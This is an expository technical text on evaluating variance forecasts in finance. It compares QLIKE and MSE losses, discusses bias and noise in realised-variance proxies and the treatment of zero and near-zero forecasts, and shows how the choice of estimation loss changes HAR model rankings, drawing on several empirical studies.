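A test using QLIKE can detect the same flaw in a forecast with far fewer days of data than a test using MSE. Suppose one forecast always equals the true variance and another is always 20% too high. Assume that returns are normally distributed, that the proxy is the squared return and, for simplicity, that the loss differences are independent from day to day.

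If the variance never changes, the expected t-statistic reaches 1.96 after about 770 days under MSE and 870 under QLIKE. If one day in twenty has ten times the usual variance, the MSE figure rises to about 10,900 days, or 43 years of trading. The QLIKE figure is still 870, because the loss depends only on ratios and the percentage errors haven't changed.

The turbulent days contribute 84% of the expected difference in MSE but more than 99% of its variance. The calm days make up 95% of the sample but hardly affect the result, so an MSE test on ten years of data is in effect a test on six months of turbulent days.

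In more extreme cases the loss difference has infinite variance, and the usual t-statistic has no theoretical basis. Patton's 2006 version gives conditions that rule this out for each loss in the robust, homogeneous family. The forecasts must stay above some positive minimum, and certain moments must be finite. The moment of order q is the mean of the variable's absolute value raised to the power q, and fat tails make high-order moments infinite. The table gives the required orders when the proxy is the squared return.

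| Shape parameter b | Finite moments of the variance forecast | Finite moments of the return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 (MSE) | 4 | 8 |
| −1 | 2.74 | 5.47 |
| −2 (QLIKE) | just over 0.74 | just over 4 |
| −5 | none | just over 4 |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, though they can matter in practice. If returns follow a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, only their moments below order six are finite. RiskMetrics forecasts are weighted averages of past squared returns, so their fourth moment is then infinite, and the difference in MSE loss between RiskMetrics and a rolling window has infinite variance. The difference in QLIKE loss has finite variance as long as the forecasts stay above some positive constant.

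### Patton and Sheppard's simulations

Patton and Sheppard measured how the choice of robust loss affects the test when the better forecast is known. They simulated normal returns from a GARCH(1,1) process with 95% persistence, meaning that on average 95% of any deviation from the long-run variance carries over to the next day. Forecast A is the true variance multiplied by a random error with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Forecast B has an independent error of the same kind and the correct long-run variance, but its persistence ranges from 80% to 100%. The forecasts are equally good when B's persistence is 95%, and otherwise A is meant to be better.

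They ran the Diebold–Mariano test with six values of b between −5 and 2, on samples of 100 to 1,000 days, using three volatility proxies: the squared return, realised variance from half-hour returns, and realised variance from five-minute returns.

When two forecasts are equally good, a test at the 5% level should reject equality in 5% of samples. In simulations with 1,000 days of data, the test rejected it in 5% of samples under QLIKE, 4% under MSE and 2% at b = 2. Patton and Sheppard suspect that the test rejects too rarely at high values of b because some moments of returns are not finite. For b = 2, Patton's conditions require a finite sixteenth moment. The simulated returns have a finite eighth moment but not a finite tenth, so they only just meet the condition for MSE and fail the one for b = 2.

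The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Patton and Sheppard adjusted for the different false-rejection rates and plotted power against B's persistence for samples of 100 and 250 days, using squared returns and half-hour realised variance. QLIKE had the highest power in three of the four plots. Power averaged over all levels of persistence peaked near b = −2 in every case except the smallest sample with squared returns, and it fell markedly at high values of b.

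The proxy affected power even more than the loss did. In the plots, average power runs up to 30% with squared returns and up to 90% with half-hour realised variance. In a related test of whether a single forecast is optimal, 100 days of half-hour realised variance gave about as much power as 1,000 days of squared returns.

Normally distributed returns are an easy case for MSE, and Patton and Sheppard expect the losses with b of zero or more to do worse on real returns, which have fatter tails and jumps. Their results are a good reason to prefer QLIKE for detecting that one forecast is closer to the truth at all levels of variance. They don't help when each model is better at different levels. A more powerful test under QLIKE then detects sooner which model has the lower average QLIKE, but the other model may have the lower average MSE.

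### Noise widens the error without moving the difference

Under a robust loss, noise in an unbiased proxy makes the estimated difference in average loss less precise but does not bias it. Holzmann and Klar prove this for all losses that are consistent for the mean.

In Bregman notation, the proxy x enters A's loss minus B's only through the term

[φ′(h_B) − φ′(h_A)] x

The forecasts are fixed the evening before, so the variance of the day's loss difference, given what was known then, is the variance of x multiplied by the square of the bracketed term. A less noisy proxy reduces this variance.

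Over many days, the total variance of the differences has a second part, from day-to-day changes in the expected difference. This part is the same for every unbiased proxy, so a better proxy reduces the total variance, but never below that amount.

Realised variance from 78 five-minute returns has 1/78 of the squared return's noise variance. For the forecast that is always 20% too high, using realised variance cuts the number of days needed to detect the difference under QLIKE from 870 to 11, also a factor of 78, because the expected difference is the same every day. Under MSE, the number falls from 10,900 to about 190, a factor of only 57, because the expected difference is much larger on turbulent days and no proxy can reduce that variation.

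The theorem covers only the variance of a single day's difference. The test's standard error also includes covariances between days, so the effect on power needs to be checked by simulation.

Holzmann and Klar simulated 1,500 daily returns from a GARCH(1,1) process and compared 1,000 forecasts from GARCH(1,1) with forecasts from three ARCH models, a simpler type that uses only a fixed number of past squared returns. They re-estimated each model on a moving window of 500 days. The table shows t-statistics from one simulated sample. A positive value favours the model named first. ARCH(7) uses seven past squared returns, so it should approximate the true process better than ARCH(1) or ARCH(2).

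| Comparison | MSE, squared return | MSE, realised variance | QLIKE, realised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH(1,1) against ARCH(1) | 0.79 | 3.98 | 5.59 |
| GARCH(1,1) against ARCH(2) | 1.01 | 3.92 | 5.52 |
| GARCH(1,1) against ARCH(7) | 0.98 | 3.51 | 4.39 |
| ARCH(7) against ARCH(1) | −0.19 | 2.47 | 3.64 |
| ARCH(7) against ARCH(2) | 0.15 | 2.35 | 3.49 |

With squared returns and MSE, no difference in average loss is significant, and ARCH(7) ranks slightly behind ARCH(1). With realised variance, every comparison is significant and in the expected direction. Averages over 500 simulated samples show the same pattern. The gain from realised variance is smaller when the intraday returns have very fat tails.

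The evidence from real data is less uniform. Holzmann and Klar compared five models on 1,261 days of returns for Bitcoin, Ethereum and XRP, using either squared daily returns or the sum of 24 squared hourly returns. The hourly data made tests under QLIKE considerably more powerful, but for Bitcoin they made little difference to tests under MSE. Tests were more powerful under QLIKE than under MSE for Bitcoin and Ethereum, but less powerful for XRP. Holzmann and Klar know of no theorem that implies QLIKE should give more power, so its usual advantage is an empirical finding.

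Wang, An and Zhu (2021), in *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies*, also stress that a noisy proxy can easily reverse the ranking of models in a short sample, even under a robust loss. They propose limiting the influence of extreme returns on the proxy, which adds a little bias but greatly reduces the noise. They loosen the limit as the sample grows and noise matters less, so the bias shrinks. On Bitcoin data, their proxy gave more stable rankings than an ordinary weighted average of squared returns when the sample was short, and similar ones when it was long.

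### When the proxy is only approximately right

Patton's theory requires an exactly unbiased proxy, however many intraday returns it uses. This is plausible for realised variance but not for many other measures. Realised correlation, for instance, is a ratio of estimates, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Li and Patton (2017), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Accuracy using High Frequency Data*, instead study when the error in a high-frequency proxy is small enough to ignore.

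The "true hypothesis" is that two forecasts have equal expected losses against the real target, and the "proxy hypothesis" is that they have equal expected losses against the proxy. The Diebold–Mariano test examines the proxy hypothesis. It is also valid for the true hypothesis if replacing the target with the proxy changes the expected loss difference by an amount that is negligible compared with the test's standard error.

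The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of days. For most high-frequency proxies, the gap shrinks at least as fast as √Δ, where Δ is the interval between intraday prices. The typical condition is therefore that T × Δ goes to zero. A bias too small to notice in one year of data can produce a significant result in twenty, so a longer sample needs a more accurate proxy. Quadrupling the number of days requires intervals a quarter as long. Some estimators that correct for bid–ask bounce converge more slowly and would need intervals a sixteenth as long.

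This approach covers losses that aren't robust in Patton's sense, including absolute error. Li and Patton's main example of a target is the variance that actually accumulates during the day, while Patton's target is the expected value of that variance. A nearly perfect proxy makes it safe to compare absolute errors against the accumulated variance, but the best forecast under absolute error is the median of that variance, not its expected value.

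In their application, Li and Patton compare forecasts of the correlation between stock returns. Adding high-frequency data to a standard model improved its forecasts under a range of proxies for the true correlation, but letting correlations rise more after both stocks fell did not.

### Judging a forecast after a single period

All these tests need many days of forecasts, which an analyst covering a newly listed company doesn't have. *Online Forecast Evaluation with High-Frequency Proxies* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating forecasts after one period, using known results about the size of the proxy's error.

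The null hypothesis is that the forecast equals the true value. If it does, any loss against the proxy comes from the proxy's own error, whose distribution is known approximately. The analyst uses that distribution to find the threshold that the loss would exceed only 5% of the time under the null hypothesis. The analyst rejects any forecast whose loss is above the threshold and treats the rest as "statistically acceptable". The acceptable forecasts form a 95% confidence set for the true value.

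Squared error and absolute error give the same set because only the order of the losses matters here. QLIKE also gives that set when the proxy is precise, because the errors are then small enough for QLIKE to behave like squared relative error.

With a coarse proxy, the errors are too large for that approximation. Li and colleagues study spot volatility, the standard deviation of returns at a particular moment, which they estimate from the high, low, opening and closing prices of short intervals. One design averages five one-minute intervals and the other uses a single five-minute interval, which is noisier. A forecast is acceptable if its ratio to the proxy falls within these limits:

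| Proxy | QLIKE | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five one-minute intervals | 0.809 to 1.255 | 0.821 to 1.279 |
| One five-minute interval | 0.639 to 1.691 | 0.677 to 1.911 |

If the five-minute proxy is 2%, forecasts from 1.28% to 3.38% pass under QLIKE, and forecasts from 1.35% to 3.82% pass under quadratic loss. A forecast of 3.6% therefore passes only under quadratic loss, and one of 1.3% only under QLIKE.

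Quadratic loss is more lenient towards high forecasts because the tolerance for squared error grows with the forecast. This amounts to judging forecasts by squared proportional error, (x/h − 1)². Squared proportional error distorts rankings by average loss, but it doesn't distort this test because the 5% threshold already allows for the proxy's noise.

Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated prices, comparing the true volatility with three forecasts: a constant equal to the recent average, a version of HAR for intraday data, and MCHAR, which adds the usual pattern of volatility over the trading day. The table shows how often each was acceptable with the five-minute proxy.

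| Forecast | QLIKE, 5 minutes ahead | QLIKE, 4 hours ahead | Quadratic, 5 minutes ahead | Quadratic, 4 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 76.8% | 76.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| HAR | 89.2% | 76.0% | 90.6% | 79.9% |
| MCHAR | 91.3% | 85.6% | 91.7% | 86.4% |
| True volatility | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The true volatility passes 95% of the time, as it should. A real forecaster couldn't expect to match that four hours ahead, because volatility changes in the meantime. Li and colleagues conclude that both dynamic models dominate the constant. But at four hours, HAR is no better than the constant because it ignores the time of day.

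The constant forecast's pass rate is high more because the proxy is coarse than because the forecast is good. With the more precise one-minute design, its pass rate under QLIKE at five minutes ahead falls to 47%, compared with 87% for MCHAR.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to Arm, a chip designer that listed on Nasdaq on 14 September 2023. They trained the models on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 and gradually replaced its data with Arm's own. After the first forecast, all the models passed for about 45 minutes, probably helped by very wide confidence intervals. Some forecasts failed later that day as the intervals narrowed, and the method detected this almost immediately.

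Over the first 100 trading days, MCHAR had the highest pass rate at every reported horizon under both losses. Under QLIKE, it passed 78% of the time for forecasts five minutes ahead and 69% for forecasts four hours ahead. HAR passed 75% and 54% of the time, and a GARCH model with a time-of-day pattern passed 69% and 61%.

However, the model with the highest pass rate can still have the highest average MSE or QLIKE, because a forecast just outside the limits lowers the pass rate as much as one that is ten times too high.

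## Biased proxies, zeros and forecasts near zero

Patton's theorem assumes that the proxy is right on average, that proxy and forecast are both variances, and that forecasts stay above some positive minimum. Each assumption can fail in practice, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

### A proxy that leaves out the night

Suppose the proxy x averages 80% of the target σ². Under a robust loss, the difference between two forecasts' losses is linear in the proxy, so averaging replaces x with 0.8σ² instead of σ². Every robust loss then has its lowest expected value at a forecast 20% too low, and a larger sample makes that forecast more likely to beat an accurate one.

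Many other forecasts that are too low also score better than the true variance. If the true variance is 1, this holds for any forecast between 0.60 and 1 under MSE and between 0.65 and 1 under QLIKE. Both losses also rank a forecast that is 25% too low above one that is 10% too low, so agreement between them doesn't show that a ranking is correct.

Missing overnight returns are a common cause of bias, because realised variance computed from a stock exchange's trading hours covers only the open to the close. That is fine if open-to-close variance is the target and every model forecasts it. But a HAR model fitted to this measure forecasts trading-hours variance, while a GARCH model fitted to close-to-close returns forecasts variance over the full 24 hours. If 20% of the 24-hour variance arises overnight, a perfect GARCH forecast is 25% above the proxy's mean, which adds 0.023 to its expected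 QLIKE.

That handicap is large compared with the gap between the best pre-trained network and Log-HAR in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, which is only 0.004 on 40 US stocks (0.194 and 0.198, one day ahead). The study leaves out Realized GARCH models, which forecast the variance of the daily return and would need an extra equation to forecast realised volatility.

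An analyst who wants the full-day variance can add the squared overnight return to RV. The sum is unbiased if returns have mean zero and the overnight return is uncorrelated with the daytime return, but a single squared return is very noisy. If the overnight period accounts for 20% of the full-day variance and returns are normal, the standard deviation of the error is 31% of the target, about twice the 16% for five-minute RV in a market with no overnight gap.

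Dividing RV by 0.8 keeps the error at 16%, but this works only if the overnight share is the same every day. Companies often announce earnings outside trading hours. If 60% of an announcement day's variance arises overnight, the rescaled proxy averages half the true variance, and a forecast that correctly accounts for the announcement scores worse than one that leaves it out.

The choice of target matters most when the missing hours are the subject of the study. Ebadollahyvahed and Umeorah (2026), in *Weekend Crypto Volatility and Monday Market Risk*, ask whether cryptocurrency volatility over a weekend helps predict Monday's variance for the S&P 500, gold and a US Treasury bond fund. Their proxy, the Garman–Klass estimator, uses the day's open, high, low and close:

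½[log(high/low)]² − (2 log 2 − 1)[log(close/open)]²

Adding a weekend cryptocurrency factor to HAR reduced QLIKE by 11–22% in the period after 2024, though the statistical evidence varied across the three markets. The paper notes that its proxy leaves out the move from Friday's close to Monday's open. The result is therefore useful for someone who opens a position on Monday morning, but less useful for judging the risk of holding stocks over the weekend, which includes that move.

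### Trading frictions

Frictions such as bid–ask bounce bias RV upwards. Suppose each recorded price differs from the true value by an independent error with variance ω². The return over an interval contains two of these errors, one from each end, which add 2ω² to its expected square. With m intervals in the day,

E(RV) = σ² + 2mω²

The next table uses a daily variance of 0.00025, which *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* gives as typical for a US stock, and assumes pricing errors with a standard deviation of 0.02%. The last column is the sampling error without frictions.

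| Interval | Returns per day | Upward bias | Standard deviation of sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 13 | 0.4% | 39% |
| 5 minutes | 78 | 2.5% | 16% |
| 1 minute | 390 | 12% | 7% |
| 1 second | 23,400 | 749% | 1% |

The bias is a fixed amount, so it is proportionally larger on calm days. With five-minute returns, it is 10% of the day's variance when that variance is a quarter of its typical level, and 0.6% when it is four times the typical level. QLIKE gives calm days more weight than MSE does, so the bias affects QLIKE more.

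Five-minute sampling is the usual compromise. More elaborate estimators, such as the realised kernel, use finer data and correct for the correlation between neighbouring returns that arises when prices bounce between bid and ask. They need clean tick-by-tick prices.

A small bias may do little harm when the models share it. Bollerslev, Patton and Quaedvlieg (2016), in *Exploiting the Errors*, introduced HARQ, a version of HAR that gives yesterday's RV less weight when it is imprecisely measured. They simulated noisy prices and compared five models using RV from ten-, five- and one-minute returns. The rankings were very similar when they compared the models using the true variance instead, even though HARQ's MSE was only about 1% below HAR's with five-minute returns. They had fitted all five models to the same RV, so any bias in its level affected all the forecasts.

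### Ranges and long averages

A proxy based on the day's high and low has its own biases. Trading is not continuous, so the recorded high and low can miss the true extremes, which makes the range too small. The range also leaves out overnight moves. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* uses such a proxy for eight stock indices and defines the observed range measure as the target, which removes the bias by definition. Its results therefore carry over to forecasts of the variance only if the range measure is a good proxy for the variance.

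Averaging a proxy over a long window is a more serious problem. *Information Flow and Market Risk* uses the Yang–Zhang estimator, which includes overnight returns, but calculates it over the latest 252 trading sessions. At the shortest horizon, the target shares 250 of its 252 sessions with the most recent volatility figure available to the models.

Suppose the daily variance has been 1 for a year and will jump to 10 tomorrow. A 252-day average rises only to about 1.04. If that average is the proxy, a forecaster who correctly predicts 10 has a QLIKE of 1.37, and one who predicts no change has 0.0006. The average is a poor proxy for tomorrow's variance because its error is predictable.

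In *Information Flow and Market Risk*, repeating the last available value gives the lowest average QLIKE at all three horizons, about 0.0003 at the shortest. The paper acknowledges that Patton's results do not prove that the smoothed target it uses is an unbiased proxy for the next session's variance.

Overlapping targets also make loss differences persist for about a year, so ordinary standard errors are too small. When the study's standard errors allowed for correlation only over the forecast horizon, adding news data to HAR significantly improved QLIKE in two of 33 combinations of stock and horizon and significantly worsened it in 30. When they allowed for correlation over at least 252 sessions, adding news data significantly improved QLIKE in none of the combinations and significantly worsened it in three.

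### Square roots and logarithms

Taking the square root or logarithm of an unbiased variance proxy gives a biased proxy for the volatility or log variance, so MSE on volatilities or log variances is not a robust way to compare variance forecasts.

Even so, *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* and *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* report MSE on the volatility scale and QLIKE on the variance scale. Ebadollahyvahed and Umeorah do the same, but with root mean squared error instead of MSE. Volatility is easier to interpret, and squaring the forecasts before computing QLIKE preserves QLIKE's guarantee. But if the two losses rank models differently, the reason may be the difference in scale rather than the choice between MSE and QLIKE.

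More accurate measurement doesn't remove the problem. Patton calculates that five-minute returns leave a distortion of less than 1%, but he assumes that the day's variance is fixed the evening before. In practice, much of that variance is unpredictable. Suppose that, given the evening's information, log variance is normal with standard deviation s. A forecast equal to the expected variance then has an expected normalised QLIKE of s²/2. Log-HAR's average of about 0.19 would correspond to s of roughly 0.6.

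With s = 0.6, the best variance forecast under squared error on volatilities is exp(−s²/4) times the expected variance, or 9% below it. Under squared log error, the best forecast is exp(−s²/2) times the expected variance, or 16% below it. Both figures hold even if the analyst measures each day's variance perfectly.

Someone who wants to forecast log variance can use squared log error, but needs an unbiased proxy for log variance. Correcting the bias in the log of the squared return requires knowing the distribution of returns, though Patton notes that approximate corrections for realised variance need only mild assumptions.

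Hoga and Dimitriadis make a related point about robustness: the fewer distributions the analyst allows for the proxy, the more losses are exactly robust.

### Days when the proxy is zero

The squared daily return x is zero whenever a stock closes at the same price two days running. Normalised QLIKE is then infinite for every model because it contains −log x. The other form, log h + x/h, becomes log h, so the losses of two models with forecasts h₁ and h₂ differ by log(h₁/h₂). An analyst who uses this form can keep these days and still rank the models.

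Patton's theorem assumes that the proxy has a density, so the proxy can't equal zero with positive probability. MSE and QLIKE don't need this assumption, because only the proxy's mean affects their expected rankings.

Genuine zeros belong in the sample. If 5% of days have a zero squared return and the analyst drops them, the average of the remaining days is about 5% higher, and so is the best forecast. False zeros, such as those from closed markets or missing prices, lower both if they stay in. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* treats days as missing if the market was closed or the recorded high is not above the low.

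Ebadollahyvahed and Umeorah also treat zeros as missing, but replace them with the previous available value. For the Garman–Klass estimator, a zero means that the price did not move all day, which for the S&P 500 is almost certainly a data error. Filling the gap this way is convenient for building predictors, but on a day used for scoring it gives a perfect score to a model that repeats yesterday's value.

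Another common fix is to replace zeros with a tiny positive number. This hardly changes the proxy's mean, so rankings are preserved, but it can greatly inflate normalised QLIKE. If the substitute is one hundred-millionth of the forecast, the day's loss is 17.4. If this happens on 1% of days, it adds 0.17 to every model's average loss, nearly doubling a typical value of 0.19. The percentage improvement of one model over another is then nearly halved.

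### Forecasts close to zero

A forecast close to zero distorts the comparison between models more, because it affects only the model that made it. If the outcome is 1 and the forecast is 0.01, QLIKE is 94.4 and the squared error is 0.98. Over 1,000 days, that one forecast adds 0.094 to the model's average QLIKE and 0.001 to its MSE.

If forecasts can come arbitrarily close to zero, expected QLIKE may not exist. For example, if a model's forecasts h are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the mean of 1/h is infinite, so the average loss does not converge as the sample grows.

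Linear regressions on variance can produce forecasts that are close to zero or negative. HARQ, for example, puts less weight on yesterday's RV when that RV is measured with more error. For the S&P 500, the weight was about 0.5 on normal days but fell below 0.1 on 10 October 2008, when the index swung sharply. On an even more extreme day, the weight could become negative and multiply a very large RV, which could make the forecast negative. Log-HAR avoids negative forecasts because converting a logarithm back to a variance always gives a positive number.

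QLIKE is undefined for negative forecasts, so the analyst has to replace them, and studies do this in different ways:

- **A fixed floor.** *Information Flow and Market Risk* raises any annualised volatility forecast below 10⁻⁶ to that value before computing QLIKE. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* uses 10⁻⁴ for both forecasts and outcomes, with daily volatility in percentage points.
- **Replacement by the mean.** Under the rule from Bollerslev and colleagues, a forecast outside the range of outcomes in the estimation window becomes the average outcome in that window. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* applies this to three extended HAR models, including HARQ.
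- **Clipping.** The same study moves any forecast outside the range of the past 1,000 days to the nearest end of that range, for all 17 of its models.

The choice can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose model B has an average QLIKE of 0.200 over 1,000 days. Model A averages 0.190 on 999 of those days, but on the remaining day it forecasts −0.3 and the outcome is 5. Past outcomes ranged from 0.1 to 30, with a mean of 1.2.

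| Treatment of A's forecast | Forecast used | QLIKE that day | A's average QLIKE | Squared error that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | undefined | undefined | 28.1 |
| Floor of 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 25.0 |
| Floor of 0.01 | 0.01 | 493 | 0.683 | 24.9 |
| Clipping | 0.1 | 45.1 | 0.235 | 24.0 |
| Replacement by the mean | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.192 | 14.4 |

A ranks first only if the analyst replaces its forecast with the mean. Under MSE, the treatment changes A's average by at most 0.014.

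A very low floor on forecasts makes QLIKE computable but still allows very large losses. With the floor of 10⁻⁴ in *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility*, an ordinary outcome of 0.7 would give a QLIKE of 49 million. The study's reported QLIKE averages are all below 0.7, so no forecast can have reached the floor on an ordinary day. A fixed floor also makes QLIKE depend on units, since 10⁻⁴ is a far lower volatility in percentage points than in decimals.

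Replacement by the mean gives absurdly low forecasts too small a loss and correct forecasts of record volatility too large a loss. With the same past outcomes, suppose a model correctly forecasts 40. Replacing the forecast with the mean, 1.2, gives a QLIKE of 28.8, while clipping it to 30 gives 0.046. Replacement can also give nearly identical forecasts very different losses. If the outcome is 5, a forecast of 0.101 is kept and has a QLIKE of about 45, while a forecast of 0.099 is replaced with 1.2 and has a QLIKE of 1.7.

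*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* uses clipping because it needs no arbitrary constant. Clipping rarely changed a forecast and mattered mainly for Toto, a network pre-trained on data from monitoring computer systems. Even after clipping, one of the 50 assets, a futures contract, accounted for 15.7% of Toto's total QLIKE at the five-day horizon. The main ranking therefore uses each asset's loss relative to Log-HAR, so that assets with large losses don't count for more.

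All these treatments of forecasts are compatible with Patton's theorem if they use only past data and keep forecasts above a positive minimum, because the adjusted forecast is still a forecast made the evening before. The evaluation then compares each model together with its adjustment rule, so readers need to know the rule, its units and how many of each model's forecasts it changed.

*Information Flow and Market Risk* records every use of its floor and keeps the MSE with and without it. Its main forecasts never needed the floor, so their two MSEs are identical. In the example above, clipping one forecast instead of replacing it would have put A behind B, but a reader who saw only A's average of 0.192 would not know that.

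## Forecasts built for one loss and scored by another

The loss used to estimate a model's parameters can change the ranking, as can clipping its forecasts afterwards. Researchers usually fit HAR by ordinary least squares on realised variance, which minimises squared error, and many then rank its forecasts by QLIKE.

### How the estimation loss shapes a forecast

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's variance as β times today's. On nine days out of ten, today's variance is 1 and tomorrow's is 1.5. On the tenth, today's is 10 and tomorrow's is 8.

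| Fitted by | β | Calm-day forecast (truth 1.5) | Turbulent-day forecast (truth 8) | MSE | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.86 | 0.86 | 8.58 | 0.40 | 0.171 |
| QLIKE | 1.43 | 1.43 | 14.30 | 3.97 | 0.015 |

Each version scores better under the loss used to fit it. The least-squares β is close to 0.8, the right value for the turbulent day, because errors on that day are so large. The QLIKE β is the simple average of the ratio of tomorrow's variance to today's, so the turbulent day gets only a tenth of the weight.

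The same thing happens in any linear model, including HAR. Write x for the outcome, h for the forecast and z for one of the predictors. Least squares chooses the coefficients so that, for every predictor,

Σ z(x − h) = 0

while minimising QLIKE requires

Σ z(x − h)/h² = 0

Fitting by QLIKE is weighted least squares with weights of 1/h², where h is each day's forecast. Weighting by 1/h instead would minimise the loss halfway between MSE and QLIKE in Patton's family (b = −1). Regressing the logarithm of variance also favours proportional accuracy, because squared log error is about twice QLIKE when errors are small.

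In the example, the two fits differ only because the model wrongly omits an intercept. With an intercept, the forecast 0.78 + 0.72 × today's variance is exactly right on both kinds of day and minimizes both losses. A correctly specified model has the same best parameters under every robust loss.

With limited data, the weights still matter for a correct model because they affect how precisely it is estimated. Realised variance differs more from its forecast on turbulent days, so those days provide less information about the coefficients. Weighted least squares is most precise when each day's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of that day's error. If the standard deviation of the error is proportional to the forecast h, those weights are proportional to 1/h², as in QLIKE. A QLIKE fit can then produce better forecasts than ordinary least squares, even when scored by MSE.

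### Should the two losses match?

Whether to estimate with the evaluation loss thus depends on which problem is worse, a wrong model or imprecise coefficients. Cipollini, Gallo and Palandri (2019) tested this in *Realized variance modeling*, using 28 large US stocks from 2005 to 2015. They estimated each model on five years of data, scored its forecasts over the following year, and then moved the window forward, for six tests per stock and 168 in all. They fitted the models with four losses (squared error on variances, on standard deviations and on logarithms, and QLIKE) and scored every version by all four.

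Fitting and scoring a model with the same loss worked best when that loss was QLIKE or squared log error. Under squared error on variances or standard deviations, models fitted on logarithms won most often and had the lowest average loss. They beat least squares on variances even when forecasts were scored by squared error on variances, although the researchers had capped the three most extreme observations for each stock. This suggests that imprecise coefficients were the bigger problem.

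A model fitted to log variance scores worse under QLIKE if its forecasts are exponentiated without a correction, because the results fall below the mean variance. In the earlier example, where the shortfall was 16%, this adds 0.017 to a minimum expected QLIKE of 0.18. That may be why fitting by QLIKE still gave the best results when forecasts were scored by QLIKE.

### One HAR model, several fits

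In *A Practical Guide to Harnessing the HAR Volatility Model*, Clements and Preve (2019) kept HAR's three predictors and changed how they estimated its coefficients. They used three stock indices and re-estimated every model on a moving window of 1,000 days. The table gives QLIKE for the S&P 500 from 1997 to 2013, relative to HAR fitted by ordinary least squares. The longer-horizon forecasts are for average variance over the forecast horizon.

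| Version | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARQ, ordinary least squares | 0.996 | 0.955 | 1.020 | 1.031 |
| HAR, least absolute error | 0.969 | 0.877 | 0.891 | 0.919 |
| HAR, weights from a GARCH model of its errors | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.961 |
| HAR, weights of 1/fitted variance | 0.898 | 0.826 | 0.838 | 0.862 |
| HAR, weights of 1/RV | 0.894 | 0.806 | 0.811 | 0.825 |
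| HAR on logarithms | 0.896 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.840 |
| HAR on fourth roots | 0.902 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.838 |

Every alternative fit beats ordinary least squares at every horizon. Plain HAR with better weights also beats HARQ, which needs extra intraday data to measure how precise each day's RV is. Across all three indices, the 1/RV weights reduced QLIKE by 3–24% compared with ordinary least squares. If a new model beats a least-squares HAR by 10% under QLIKE, its whole advantage may therefore come from the way the benchmark was fitted.

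Anyone copying the 1/RV scheme should take the weight from a day before the one being forecast, because dividing a day's squared error by its own RV makes the harmonic mean of RV the best forecast. When log variance has a standard deviation of 0.6, the harmonic mean is 30% below the arithmetic mean.

Clements and Preve scored forecasts only by QLIKE, citing Patton and Sheppard's finding that it gives more powerful tests. Their results don't show whether the better-weighted models lost any accuracy under MSE.

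How often the analyst re-estimates the model may also matter. Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, fitted HAR to the logarithm of realised variance for 1,445 US stocks. Its root mean squared error rose substantially when they re-estimated it every two or five days instead of daily. With a suitable fitting scheme, HAR beat their machine-learning models under both MSE and QLIKE when all the models used only past volatility and the VIX. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* found a smaller effect on 50 assets, where re-estimating Log-HAR every 22 days instead of daily raised its QLIKE by at most 2.5%.

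### Choosing a forecast by MSE

A mismatch can also arise after estimation, when an analyst uses one loss to choose among forecasts and another to judge the choice. Green and colleagues tested this with neural networks that forecast 10, 20 or 30 days of log realised variance at once. Such a network can be run once for the whole period, or its first few forecasts can be kept and fed back in as data for another run. The study tried eight block sizes (the number of days kept from each run), so each trained network produced eight sets of forecasts.

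They then used a validation period to pick the best set, pick a few sets for a simple average, or fit a weighted combination by least squares. Every choice minimised squared error on log variance. They scored the results on later data by the same loss and by QLIKE on the variance scale, both relative to the network's default forecast.

Weighted combinations of three sets reduced squared log error more than simple averages of three sets did. At the 30-day horizon, their median loss was 4.7% below the default's, compared with 1.7% for the simple averages. But among combinations that beat the default on squared log error, the simple averages were more likely to beat it on QLIKE too.

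One likely reason is that least-squares weights need not add up to one, so they can change a forecast's overall level as well as blend its parts. Squared log error, unlike QLIKE, penalises forecasts of half and double the truth equally. The study also converted log forecasts to variances without a correction, which tends to make them too low. A combination that lowered them further could gain little or nothing under QLIKE. Green and colleagues conclude that analysts should choose using the loss that matters for the intended use.

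### Lower MSE, higher QLIKE

The level of the forecasts also explains much of a disagreement in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*. The study compares nine pre-trained networks with eight econometric models on 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The networks receive up to 1,000 days of past volatility but are not trained on the series they forecast. The target is volatility on a single day, one, five or 22 trading days ahead.

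The next table gives average losses across the 50 assets, with MSE in millionths. TimesFM 2.5 has 200 million parameters, while Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), the smallest network in the study, has fewer than one million.

| Model | MSE, 1 day | MSE, 5 days | MSE, 22 days | QLIKE, 1 day | QLIKE, 5 days | QLIKE, 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 31.5 | 46.0 | 64.2 | 0.194 | 0.289 | 0.507 |
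| TimesFM 2.5 | 30.8 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 0.193 | 0.307 | 0.587 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 31.1 | 45.4 | 61.4 | 0.207 | 0.315 | 0.603 |
| TTM | 31.5 | 45.2 | 59.7 | 0.190 | 0.285 | 0.499 |

At 22 days, TimesFM has a 5% lower MSE than Log-HAR but a 16% higher QLIKE. The study computes MSE on volatilities and QLIKE on their squares, so the two losses have different targets. The different weight they give to turbulent and calm days may also contribute to the disagreement.

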